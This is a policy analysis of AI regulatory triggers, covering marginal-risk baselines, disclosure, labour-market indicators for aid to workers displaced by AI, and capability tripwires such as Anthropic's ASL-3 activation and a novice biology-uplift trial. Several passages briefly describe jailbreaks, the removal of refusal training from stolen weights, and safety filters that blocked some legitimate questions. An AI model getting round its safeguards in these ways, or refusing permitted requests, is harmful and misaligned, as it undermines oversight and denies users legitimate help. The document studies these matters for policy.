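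Casado's test is also difficult to apply because marginal risk depends on the baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the risk without language models from historical frequencies and past cases, then estimates how much the models add. This can work for cyberattacks, which have a long history, but not in the same way for loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, because there is no earlier rate to compare with. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk only where AI worsens an existing danger, and measures the increase in absolute terms. A 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks, for example, would kill far more people than the same percentage rise in deaths from shark attacks.

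The baseline can also move. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers variously compare a new model with an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or their competitors' models. Suppose one kind of attack has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year without AI, and each new model raises that chance by a tenth. A regulator who acts only when a model is 25 per cent riskier than the previous one will never act, although the chance is 2.6 per cent after ten models. A regulator who compares each model with the world before AI will act at the third model, when the chance is 1.33 per cent.

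*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes comparison with existing models as a slippery slope, especially for models that anyone can download, since their developers cannot recall them. Casado's baseline, "existing computer systems", includes more AI every year. His test could still work if a regulator fixed the baseline as of a particular date.

### Who holds the data?

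Developers know what data they trained a model on, what went wrong during development and how it performed in internal tests. They keep much of this private, sometimes for good reasons such as security or trade secrets. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and the leading companies have internal models more capable than any they sell. A government that waits for outsiders to prove the marginal risk is therefore relying on people who lack the data.

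Relying on existing law, as Casado recommends, runs into the same problem in court. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) finds that legal claims about AI often fail before trial. A rejected job applicant who suspects a biased hiring program needs evidence to get a court order for the company's records, but that evidence is in the records. Casper and colleagues add that lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because the documents could be used against them. Without a duty to keep records, some of the evidence may never exist.

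The opposite approach puts the burden of proof on the developer. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of US state policy reports, presents this as the precautionary alternative to managing risks after a technology has spread. Those who promote AI would have to show benefits that justify its use. Drug companies already have to show that a medicine is safe and effective before they sell it. But the trials of Vioxx before approval gave no sign of its effect on the heart, and AI has no equally established method of testing. Bengio and colleagues find that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Requiring such assurances would in effect ban new models, while accepting less would leave regulators largely dependent on the developers' own tests.

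### What does disclosure cost if the risk proves small?

Casper and colleagues consider the burden of registration practically negligible, since it would amount to some companies doing more paperwork than regulators intended. They also argue that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to carry out the most burdensome measures on the list, such as risk assessments. That argument is convincing for those three companies, but an independent assessment could be a serious expense for a smaller developer, and detailed reports could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses.

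Suppose ten developers each spend $5 million a year on disclosure, and an early warning could avert a loss of $10 billion. If officials always acted on the warning in time, the cost-loss rule would justify the combined $50 million once the yearly probability of the loss reached 0.5 per cent. If they acted in time in only one case in five, the probability would have to reach 2.5 per cent. The value of disclosure therefore depends heavily on whether officials use the information, and SVB's examiners had plenty of information but did not act on it in time.

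Disclosure could also lead to stricter rules later, which some companies fear more than the paperwork. Casper and colleagues argue that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not be protected from information. But policymakers can misread information, and there is no agreed normal rate of AI incident reports to compare new figures with.

### Who brings evidence to regulators?

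US agencies usually publish a proposed rule and invite comments before they adopt it. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI from ten agencies. They collected 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns. A language model extracted the citations from these comments, and about four in five of its extractions were correct when checked against comments the researchers had marked by hand.

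The table compares comments of equal length, with businesses, the largest group, set at 1.

| Commenter | All citations | Research articles |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 1 | 1 |
| University | 2.4 | about 8 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Government body | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 1.1 (no significant difference) |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Businesses mostly cited websites. About 42 per cent of citations to research were to preprints, papers not yet peer reviewed, and this share did not differ significantly between groups. More than half of the commenters on whom the researchers had data cited their own organisation's work at least once. Of these 779 commenters, 38 made 55 per cent of these self-citations, including 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses and nine universities.

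Tran and colleagues conclude that businesses' light use of evidence conflicts with industry calls for evidence-based policy. They suspect these calls may be a way to delay regulation, but their data cannot show motive. Citation counts also do not measure quality, a source counted as a "website" may be a detailed technical report, and firms may leave legal and government sources to their trade associations, which cited both far more often. The study also finds little support for the fear that companies use comments to swamp regulators with technical information. It does not cover lobbying or private meetings and cannot show whether any citation changed a rule.

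### Limits before harm

Bommasani, Casper and their colleagues agree that governments should adopt rules that produce evidence now. Casado's essay does not propose disclosure duties, but the marginal-risk research he wants would need much of the data that such duties would make available.

The remaining dispute is over binding limits, such as barring a company from releasing a model until it has stronger safeguards. Casado would wait until the marginal risk is understood. Bommasani and his 16 co-authors wrote that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt highly committal policies. Casper and colleagues think that a government may sometimes have to act without meeting such a standard. An if-then rule narrows this dispute, but the two sides still have to agree on the condition. A rule triggered by documented harm is close to Casado's position, while a rule triggered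 by a test result has the government act on a prediction, as governments did with CFCs.

They must also agree on who enforces the rule. Companies could make voluntary commitments, governments could require companies to write and keep their own, or governments could write the commitments themselves. The *Transformer* commentary favours requiring companies to write and keep their own, because competition tempts them to break voluntary promises and regulators know too little to write good ones. It also warns that a legislature that starts work only when a model crosses the line might need another 24 months. At METR's estimated doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task AI models can complete would grow about a hundredfold in that time.

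## Could labour-market data trigger help for workers displaced by AI?

Between April and June 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a candidate for the US Congress each proposed that the government prepare extra help for workers and release it if AI does enough damage to the job market. Only Anthropic gave numbers, and it chose the national unemployment rate as its main trigger. Payroll records already show young people falling behind in the occupations most exposed to AI. But these workers are too few to change the national rate much, and economists disagree about how much of the shortfall AI has caused.

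### Three proposals

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released a 13-page paper of policy ideas on 6 April, according to Fortune (2026). One idea in OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* is an adaptive safety net. The government would first make sure that existing programmes such as unemployment insurance and food assistance work at scale. It would then design cash payments, training and wage insurance that expand automatically when disruption from AI "exceeds defined thresholds". Wage insurance is a temporary top-up for people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. OpenAI did not define the thresholds, and its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls all the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

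Later that month Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for the US House of Representatives, announced an "AI Dividend". His campaign memo called it an insurance policy, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth*. In *AI Is Moving Fast*, Bores lists three triggers: a sustained fall in the share of people working or looking for work, falling pay in affected sectors, and a rapid rise in AI-driven productivity without matching job growth. The money would come from a tax on commercial AI use, government stakes in the leading AI companies and changes to the tax treatment of labour and capital. Bores wants economic conditions, "not political discretion", to start the programme, but he gives no numbers for the triggers. No statistical agency publishes a figure for AI-driven productivity, so officials would have to judge how much of any gain to credit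 to AI.

In June, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published a framework that describes three levels of disruption and the policies that suit each (Anthropic, 2026).

| Proposal | Indicator | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI-driven disruption | Not stated | Cash, training and wage insurance |
| Bores | Participation, pay in affected sectors, or productivity against job growth | Not stated | Payments to Americans, training, oversight of AI |
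| Anthropic, Tier 1 | Unemployment rate | About 5%, with many people changing jobs | Investment accounts for citizens, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that keep staff |
| Anthropic, Tier 2 | Unemployment rate | About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, payments to people who have used up their benefits or cannot find a first job, rules to slow displacement |
| Anthropic, Tier 3 | Unemployment rate | Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, paid for by new taxes that Anthropic has not yet chosen |

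Anthropic gives three reasons for using unemployment: people understand it, the government measures it regularly, and it directly reflects the health of the job market. It adds that people can keep their jobs while their pay and security get worse, so governments should also watch wages, participation, underemployment and labour's share of national income.

Tier 1 hardly needs a trigger, because Anthropic wants the investment accounts to start before any disruption is visible, so that savings have years to grow. The threshold matters for Tier 2, and 10 per cent is very high. Anthropic warns that the triggers for Extended Benefits, the existing programme that lengthens unemployment insurance, "can fire late and unevenly", yet those triggers start at a total unemployment rate of 6.5 per cent. In the Great Recession the national rate first passed 10 per cent in October 2009, 22 months after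 the recession began and four months after it ended. Anthropic presents its tiers as scenarios, so a government could act earlier, but it would need another figure to decide when.

Tier 2 also contains the only measure that would restrain companies using AI. Anthropic says it would support rules on the pace of displacement at that level, as long as they apply to every firm, because a company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals. That argument is reasonable, but an AI company also gains from a high threshold for such rules. The threshold for Tier 3 is even vaguer. US unemployment peaked at 14.7 per cent in April 2020, according to the first published figures, and at roughly 25 per cent in 1933.

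### A 19 per cent gap among young workers

The best-known evidence of harm comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for about one in six US workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in ADP's records from January 2021 to June 2026. They matched each job title to an estimate of AI exposure, which is how much of an occupation's work AI systems could do or already do.

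Their main exposure measure comes from a study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, which used ratings of the tasks in each occupation. A task counts fully if a language model alone could halve the time it takes, and counts half if halving the time would need extra software built around the model. If an occupation has 20 tasks, of which six count fully and eight count half, its exposure is (6 + 4) / 20, or 0.5. The score does not predict job losses. When a task takes half as long, a firm may employ fewer people, or it may sell more at a lower price and employ the same number.

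Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew by about 10 per cent. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (890 workers rather than 1,100 for every 1,000 at the start). The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025.

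Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the rate at which young workers left exposed jobs fell.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used the Anthropic Economic Index, which records what people ask Claude to do. Claude classifies the conversations by whether the user hands over a task or works through it with the model. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mainly hand tasks over. An increase of one standard deviation in this kind of use was associated with a fall of about 10 per cent for ages 22 to 25, and the effect shrank steadily with age. There was no such pattern in occupations where AI mostly assists people. This is the strongest sign that AI itself is involved, because a general slump in office work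 would not obviously depend on how people use Claude.

### What weakens the finding

The most serious difficulty is separating the effect of AI from that of education. Without adjustments, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halved to 9 points and was only weakly significant. If graduates have done badly for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, 9 points is the better estimate. But AI may be best at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the real effect.

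Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others between 2018–19 and the middle of 2020, because office workers could work from home. They had lost all of that gain by November 2022, before anyone could have used ChatGPT at work. They then fell to 17 points below where they had started. A return to normal doesn't explain this later fall, but a trigger could not easily have separated the two declines as they happened. A rule set to fire when young workers in exposed jobs fell 10 points from their best relative position would have fired before ChatGPT came out.

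Fortune (2026) reports that critics challenged the first version of the study as soon as it appeared in August 2025. One objection was that interest rates had begun to rise in March 2022, shortly before the decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and the gap barely changed. The gap also kept growing long after rates had peaked. They got similar results after leaving out technology firms and computer occupations.

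The gap is also much smaller in government data. In the American Community Survey, a large annual household survey, young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations lost 2.2 points relative to the least exposed from 2022 to 2024, and the margin of error includes zero. The payroll sample shows a loss of 13.2 points over a similar period. The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. They conflict in education, health care and public administration, where exposed jobs for young people grew strongly in the survey and shrank slightly in the payroll data. Changes to the Census Bureau's population estimates may explain part of the difference. ADP's clients in the sample are also larger than the average US employer, and young people may have moved to small firms that the sample misses.

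For these reasons, Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as patterns and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. Their method has also changed. Earlier versions led with declines of 13 and then 16 per cent, using a model that allowed for how each firm was doing overall. Those estimates shifted when the team improved its matching of job titles to occupations, so the August 2026 version leads with the simpler comparison. Researchers can reasonably change their headline measure, but a legal trigger could not depend on one that changes like this.

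### Why other studies reach different answers

California's employment department and researchers at the University of California publish a monthly count of new unemployment insurance claims, sorted by how exposed each claimant's occupation is to AI. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations up to May 2026. Claims did rise among exposed workers with college degrees, in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology industries, and have stayed high.

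These findings fit the payroll study better than they first appear to. New graduates usually cannot claim benefits, so a fall in hiring would barely show in California's count. Figures on unemployment by occupation have a similar gap. Atkinson and Yamco point out in *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure* that the national household survey records unemployed people under their last occupation. If a computer science graduate worked in a café as a student and never finds a programming job, the survey counts them as an unemployed café worker.

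A trigger would also depend on how exposure to AI is measured. The California researchers use one measure of what AI could do and another of what people already use it for. In September 2026 the three-month average was 49,900 claims on the first measure and 65,300 on the second, almost a third more. Both averages had fallen since August, by 4.4 and 9.1 per cent respectively, although monthly claims had risen slightly. A trigger would need to specify the measure and the averaging period in advance, because either choice could determine whether it fired.

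Companies surveyed in Europe give less gloomy answers. Banque de France (2026) analysed a survey of euro-area firms in which manufacturers and service companies that used AI more heavily tended to expect faster employment growth. European Central Bank economists also found that AI was not yet replacing jobs in Europe, according to the Cyprus Mail (2026). But comparing firms can hide job losses across the economy. Suppose two call centres each employ 100 people, and one adopts AI that lets 70 people do the work of 100. It cuts its prices and takes half of its rival's customers. It now needs 105 people for all its work, while its rival needs only 50. The firm that adopted AI employs 5 per cent more people, but the two firms together have cut 45 of their 200 jobs. Firms that were growing anyway may also be quicker to adopt AI, which would make AI look better for jobs than it is.

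Genre and Parpais report on a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026. Firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years, and two thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI. The French Treasury sees a slowdown in youth employment that could be linked to AI, but concludes that researchers cannot yet determine the total effect because there are few years of data and firms still use AI only modestly.

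American studies of the same question conflict too. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), the research group behind the payroll study, contrasts two findings. Johnston and Makridis found that exposed sectors gained jobs up to 2024, while Lee Tucker of the US Census Bureau found that exposed industries hired fewer young people after ChatGPT's release. Some of Tucker's trends may have begun before the release. Both findings could be right, because a sector can gain jobs overall while hiring fewer young people.

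A slower economy also explains part of the problem. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) compares five possible causes of young people's worsening job prospects between April 2023 and December 2025. The fall in job openings of all kinds was the largest cause, but demand for AI-related jobs accounted for a meaningful share, particularly among new graduates.

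### Did AI cost this person a job?

Studies of whole occupations can compare thousands of people, but a benefits office would have to decide whether a particular person lost their job to AI. Suppose an insurer dismisses 50 clerks six months after it installs an AI system, in a year when it has also lost a large client. Without the system it might have dismissed 30. Nobody can say which 20 clerks lost their jobs to AI, and even the managers may not know how many there were.

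Employers also have reasons to mislead about why they cut jobs. The French Treasury notes that companies sometimes blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons. A company that is losing money may prefer to tell investors it is modernising. If the government taxed firms for replacing workers with AI, that company would have a reason to blame a lost client instead. If extra help were available only for jobs lost to AI, dismissed workers and sympathetic employers would want to blame AI.

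The young people in the payroll study pose a harder problem, because most of them were never dismissed. If a firm hires eight graduates when it would have hired ten, it keeps no list of the other two, and they may have applied to dozens of other firms.

### How little the national rate moves

The unemployment rate avoids these questions of cause, but it barely changes when a small group loses work. Atkinson and Yamco, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, measured this with the national household survey. People aged 20 to 24 make up about 9 per cent of the labour force. The share of them working in the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4 per cent in November 2022 to 15.5 per cent in September 2025. Even if that whole fall had been people becoming unemployed, the national rate would have risen by only about 0.1 percentage points (0.9 × 0.09).

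The household survey shows that fall. The payroll study shows a larger one, 19 per cent, so it is a harder test. The young people in Atkinson and Yamco's most exposed occupations are about 9 per cent × 16.4 per cent, or 1.5 per cent, of the labour force. The payroll data give a much larger group, at most 5.7 per cent, because workers aged 22 to 25 are just under 10 per cent of the sample and 57 per cent of them held jobs in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. The true national share is probably well below that, because ADP's clients employ more people than average in exposed occupations. The table assumes a labour force of 170 million, a starting unemployment rate of 4.5 per cent, and that everyone without an exposed job is unemployed.

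| | Household survey share | Payroll share (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|
| Young people in exposed jobs | 2.5 million | 9.7 million |
| Jobs missing after a 19% fall | 0.5 million | 1.8 million |
| Rise in the unemployment rate | 0.3 points | 1.1 points |
| New unemployment rate | 4.8% | 5.6% |
| Rate if the whole group lost its jobs | 6.0% | 10.2% |

The last row matters most for Anthropic's proposal, in which Tier 2 starts at about 10 per cent. If every young worker in the exposed occupations were unemployed, the unemployment rate would still be four points below that threshold using the household survey's share, and would only just reach it using the largest share the payroll data allow.

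The effect is smaller than it appears in the table, because most of the missing workers found other jobs. In the payroll sample, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss, and total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only 1.9 per cent. This drop equals less than 0.2 per cent of all jobs in the sample.

| Trigger | Condition | Result of the 19% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Sahm rule, which detects recessions | Unemployment up 0.5 points on its low of the past year | At most 0.3 points in any year, since the gap took 43 months to open |
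| Extended Benefits, total rate | 6.5% | 4.8% to 5.6% |
| Anthropic, Tier 2 | About 10% | 4.8% to 5.6% |
| Bores, participation | Sustained decline of unstated size | A fall of 0.2 to 0.7 points from about 62%, if all of them stopped looking for work |
| Bores, pay in affected sectors | Unstated fall | Little difference in base pay so far |
| OpenAI | Unstated | Nobody can test it |

Bores's participation trigger covers people who have given up looking for work, whom the unemployment rate leaves out. But an ageing population also lowers participation, so a fall of a few tenths of a point would be weak evidence of displacement by AI. Workers in exposed jobs also do not seem to be giving up. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG, 2025), a think tank in Washington, found that the most exposed workers were the least likely to have left the labour force a year later. However, it followed people who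 already had an occupation, so the finding does not cover graduates still looking for a first job.

A trigger based on pay would have given no warning. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base salaries moved similarly in jobs more and less exposed to AI, although their data leave out bonuses and shares, which make up much of the pay in some exposed occupations. Employers rarely cut salaries, so pay may respond years after hiring does.

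Anthropic's proposed payments for people who cannot find a first job would suit the young graduates in the payroll study well. But those payments belong to Tier 2, and the graduates' difficulties alone could not raise unemployment to 10 per cent.

### Which early signs are good enough?

In June 2026 two research organisations, the European Policy Centre and the Open Markets Institute, asked economists, officials and campaigners in Brussels to rank the figures governments should watch. Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026), in *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs*, report that participants gave priority to four: vacancies for junior jobs, AI exposure and adoption by occupation, changes in firm structure caused by AI, and labour's share of GDP. The table adds two measures that researchers already publish every month, young people's employment in exposed jobs and unemployment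 claims from exposed occupations.

| Sign | Speed | Link to AI | Who is missing | How easy to distort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior vacancies | Days | Weak unless compared across occupations | Jobs that firms fill without advertising | Easy |
| Exposure and adoption by occupation | Days for usage records, months for surveys | Shows use of AI, not loss of work | Customers of companies that do not report | Easy for the AI companies that hold the records |
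| Structure of firms | Months or more | Requires a judgement about cause | New and very small firms, in most data | Fairly easy, by changing job titles |
| Labour's share of GDP | Months, with later revisions | Very weak | Nobody, but it hides all detail | Hard |
| Young people's employment in exposed jobs | About six weeks | Moderate | Freelancers and most small firms | Hard |
| Claims from exposed occupations | About two weeks | Moderate for layoffs | First-time job seekers and freelancers | Fairly hard |

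Vacancies should fall first, since a firm stops advertising before its payroll shrinks. But they fall in any downturn, so the useful measure is how much further they fall in exposed occupations than in less exposed ones. If junior vacancies drop by 30 per cent in exposed occupations and by 25 per cent elsewhere, those in exposed occupations are only 7 per cent lower than they would otherwise be. Advertisements also cost little to post, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Emma Wiles and John Horton suggesting that generative AI leads employers to post more jobs they have little intention of filling. Vacancies could therefore hold up while hiring fell, even if nobody was trying to deceive the government.

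Data on AI use come earlier still, because firms must use AI before it can replace anyone. Goodger and Wierzbicka report that most evidence on adoption comes from self-reports by people and firms, and that only AI providers can gather complete records. They argue that providers benefit when AI at work seems inevitable, and they want researchers to have a legal right to providers' data. Anthropic publishes its index voluntarily, supports reporting requirements for AI companies including itself, and accepts that one company's data are incomplete. The March 2025 edition of the index covered only Claude's consumer apps, while later ones include use through other companies' software. If a large customer moved to a rival, recorded use in its industry would fall even if the customer worked the same way as before.

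The structure of firms is the hardest of the four to turn into a rule. A shrinking share of junior staff may mean that AI now does their work, that the firm has outsourced it, or that older employees are retiring later. The Brussels participants wanted to count only changes attributable to AI, but the indicator is supposed to identify those changes in the first place. Labour's share of GDP is difficult for any one firm to manipulate, and it would eventually show whether the gains from AI were going to owners instead of workers. But it had been drifting down in the United States for about two decades before ChatGPT, and it also moves with profits over the business cycle.

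Young people's employment in exposed occupations looks like the best available warning for a small group. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* gives monthly updates, and no single employer could shift the figures much. The measure's weaknesses are its false start during the pandemic and its dependence on one private company, ADP. ADP's records are confidential, so other researchers cannot check them, and the company could end the arrangement. To put the figure in a law, a government would have to build its own version from tax records, which would take longer and might show a smaller gap, as the national survey does.

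Fast data also help only if somebody looks at them. ADP had records for every month since ChatGPT's release, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported the gap in August 2025, when it was already about 15 per cent. Anthropic and the Brussels organisers both want a permanent government unit to follow these figures. The organisers would put theirs in the European Commission's employment department and have it publish live dashboards instead of occasional reports.

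None of these signs is reliable enough to start large payments automatically. But the payroll evidence justifies asking officials to investigate, and perhaps cheap measures that a government can withdraw later. The payroll gap has widened for three years and appears in the occupations where people hand tasks to AI, and the national survey shows a similar gap in office-based industries.

### The case for helping anyone who loses a job

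Many critics of AI-specific triggers would rather strengthen unemployment insurance for everyone. A dismissed clerk has the same rent to pay whether she lost her job to software, a recession or a rival firm. If benefits don't depend on why someone lost a job, nobody has to prove the cause, and a false alarm about AI does less damage because the money still goes to people without work.

The United States has tied help to the cause of job loss before, through Trade Adjustment Assistance. It supported workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition, but they had to get the government to accept that trade was responsible. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* criticises OpenAI for suggesting similar help for "industry-specific displacement", and urges Congress to avoid rules that would keep workers from getting benefits. Anthropic's sector-specific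 support would also face the problem of deciding who qualifies. A hospital accountant and a bank accountant could lose their jobs to the same software, but only the bank accountant might work in an eligible industry.

Anthropic agrees with much of this. It calls unemployment insurance the most direct and tested way to support displaced workers, and wants extensions to be automatic and the same in every state. It points out that many states run the programme on old computer systems that were overwhelmed in the pandemic, took months to put emergency extensions in place and paid billions of dollars improperly. Without better systems, workers would get their money late even if a trigger fired on time. States could modernise these systems now without settling any argument about AI.

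However, unemployment insurance has a serious gap because it generally excludes first-time job seekers, and the evidence of harm is strongest for young people whom firms did not hire. A government could close the gap by paying anyone who has searched for work for a set number of months without success, whatever the reason. This policy would also pay some people who would soon have found work anyway, and it might lead a few to search less hard.

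The other weakness is that unemployment insurance assumes people need support only until they find a similar job. If AI permanently reduces demand for an occupation, a worker may need to retrain or accept lower pay. Wage insurance could help, and it need not depend on why the worker lost the job. Anthropic cites a US study which found that wage insurance raised employment enough to pay for itself, but it also cites less encouraging results from Canada and Germany.

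AI-specific measures are better justified for deciding who should pay. Bores's tax on AI use would raise more money as companies used more AI. The government could collect it without proving that any jobs had been lost, and could spend the proceeds on benefits for all unemployed people.

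## Can tests of AI capability serve as triggers?

Payroll records and benefit claims show harm that has already reached some workers, but safeguards against a biological attack planned with an AI model's help have to work before the first attack. AI companies therefore test their models for dangerous abilities and promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a set level. Anthropic, which has the longest record of doing this, switched on stronger safeguards in May 2025 without knowing whether its newest model needed them. Nine months later it still did not know, and it dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards fell behind.

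### How an if-then commitment works

The idea goes back to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR wanted each AI company to state in advance which dangerous abilities its protections could not handle, how it would test for early signs of them, and whether it would pause if a model developed them before the protections were ready. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked on the idea with METR, described its general form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. A company or regulator picks a threat, names the ability that would make it serious, tests new models for that ability, and requires particular safeguards once a model has it. Karnofsky calls the ability a tripwire, another term for a capability threshold.

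Karnofsky (2024) argues in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that few abilities deserve a tripwire. The risk must be very large, such as a substantial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion. The safeguards must also be hard to build, because a company can adopt quick and cheap ones as soon as a risk looks plausible. Fraud would probably not qualify, since banks could improve their defences after the first cases. His six candidates include helping an amateur to make a chemical or biological weapon, finding valuable software flaws much faster, and speeding up AI research itself.

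Naming a safeguard early also shows a company what to start building. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, reports that companies with such policies hire more security and safety staff, because managers can see that an unfinished safeguard might delay the next model. Painter is METR's policy director and advises companies on these policies, so he has an interest in the policies' success.

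By December 2025 twelve companies had published frontier AI safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) shows that nine of them set capability thresholds and eight said when they would halt development. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish their thresholds and comply with their own frameworks, but each company still chooses its own thresholds.

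### A worked example: help with biological weapons

The table follows the example in Karnofsky's primer.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Threat | A model replaces a human expert adviser, so many more people could make a weapon |
| Tripwire | With the model's advice, a malicious person would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon |
| Safeguard for users | Even determined users reliably fail to get this advice |
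| Safeguard for storage | Terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model |
| If the safeguards are not ready | The company neither releases the model nor stores it |
| Margin | The company acts when tests suggest that the model is close to the tripwire |

The storage safeguard matters because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

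Nobody can run the ideal test, in which ordinary people would try to make a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without. Researchers can use harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty instead, but such trials are slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play the part of the AI over a chat service, see where participants need most help, and turn those conversations into questions for a model. The most common tests are simpler still and consist of questions about biology and chemistry.

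Answering test questions is much easier than the real task, so a model that fails is unlikely to be a useful adviser on weapons, but one that does well may still be no help in a laboratory. Karnofsky therefore wants companies to prepare "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run within about a year. One example is testing whether a model can guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. If a model passed, no practical test could show it was harmless, and he thinks the company should assume that it might have the dangerous ability.

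Testers can also underestimate a model's capability by prompting it badly or giving it too few tools, or overestimate it because the model has memorised the answers. OpenAI keeps its baseline fixed by comparing the help each model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021.

The margin is the hardest part to measure. Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, called for a margin equal to a sixfold increase in the model's scale. A year later the company reported that its tests in one field had not aimed to establish this margin, and that its techniques could not confidently predict one. Anthropic (2026) records this in its public log of changes to the policy.

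### The alarm of May 2025

Anthropic's policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, applies to a model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also applied to any model that Anthropic had not yet shown to be far enough below that threshold, so the burden of proof fell on the company.

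Claude Opus 4 was clearly better than earlier models at some test tasks, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Anthropic "could not rule out" that the model needed the stronger ASL-3 safeguards, and that judging a model takes longer as the model nears a threshold. Anthropic released Opus 4 with those safeguards on and kept testing.

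Separate AI models now screened questions and answers and blocked a narrow range of material about biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions. It limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the model's weights, so that a thief would need a long time to copy the large files. The safeguards blocked some legitimate questions and used a moderate amount of extra computing power. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* left open removing the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

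The trigger therefore fired on weak evidence, and the response was fairly cheap and easy to reverse. Anthropic had also decided to prepare the safeguards before it had a model that might need them. But it took 20 months to get from its first policy to working safeguards, and it narrowed their requirements in the month it switched them on. From 14 May the security standard excluded all sophisticated insiders, where it had previously excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. A critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, appeared the day the company launched the model.

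### Was it a false alarm?

The best public evidence comes from a randomised trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Opus 4, with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

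| Outcome | Internet and AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but the AI group got further on average, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.6.

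The models scored better than experts on biology tests but gave little practical help. Novices often could not get accurate answers or recognise wrong ones, and participants who used the models more did no better. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

The trial is weak evidence of safety because so few people finished the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It would have needed at least 250 people in each group to have a four in five chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent. Even a 1.4-fold increase in the number of people able to make a weapon could matter if the result were a pandemic.

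The results also came late. The trial began in June 2025, and by the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows almost fivefold over those eight months. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced models could do.

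### The grey zone

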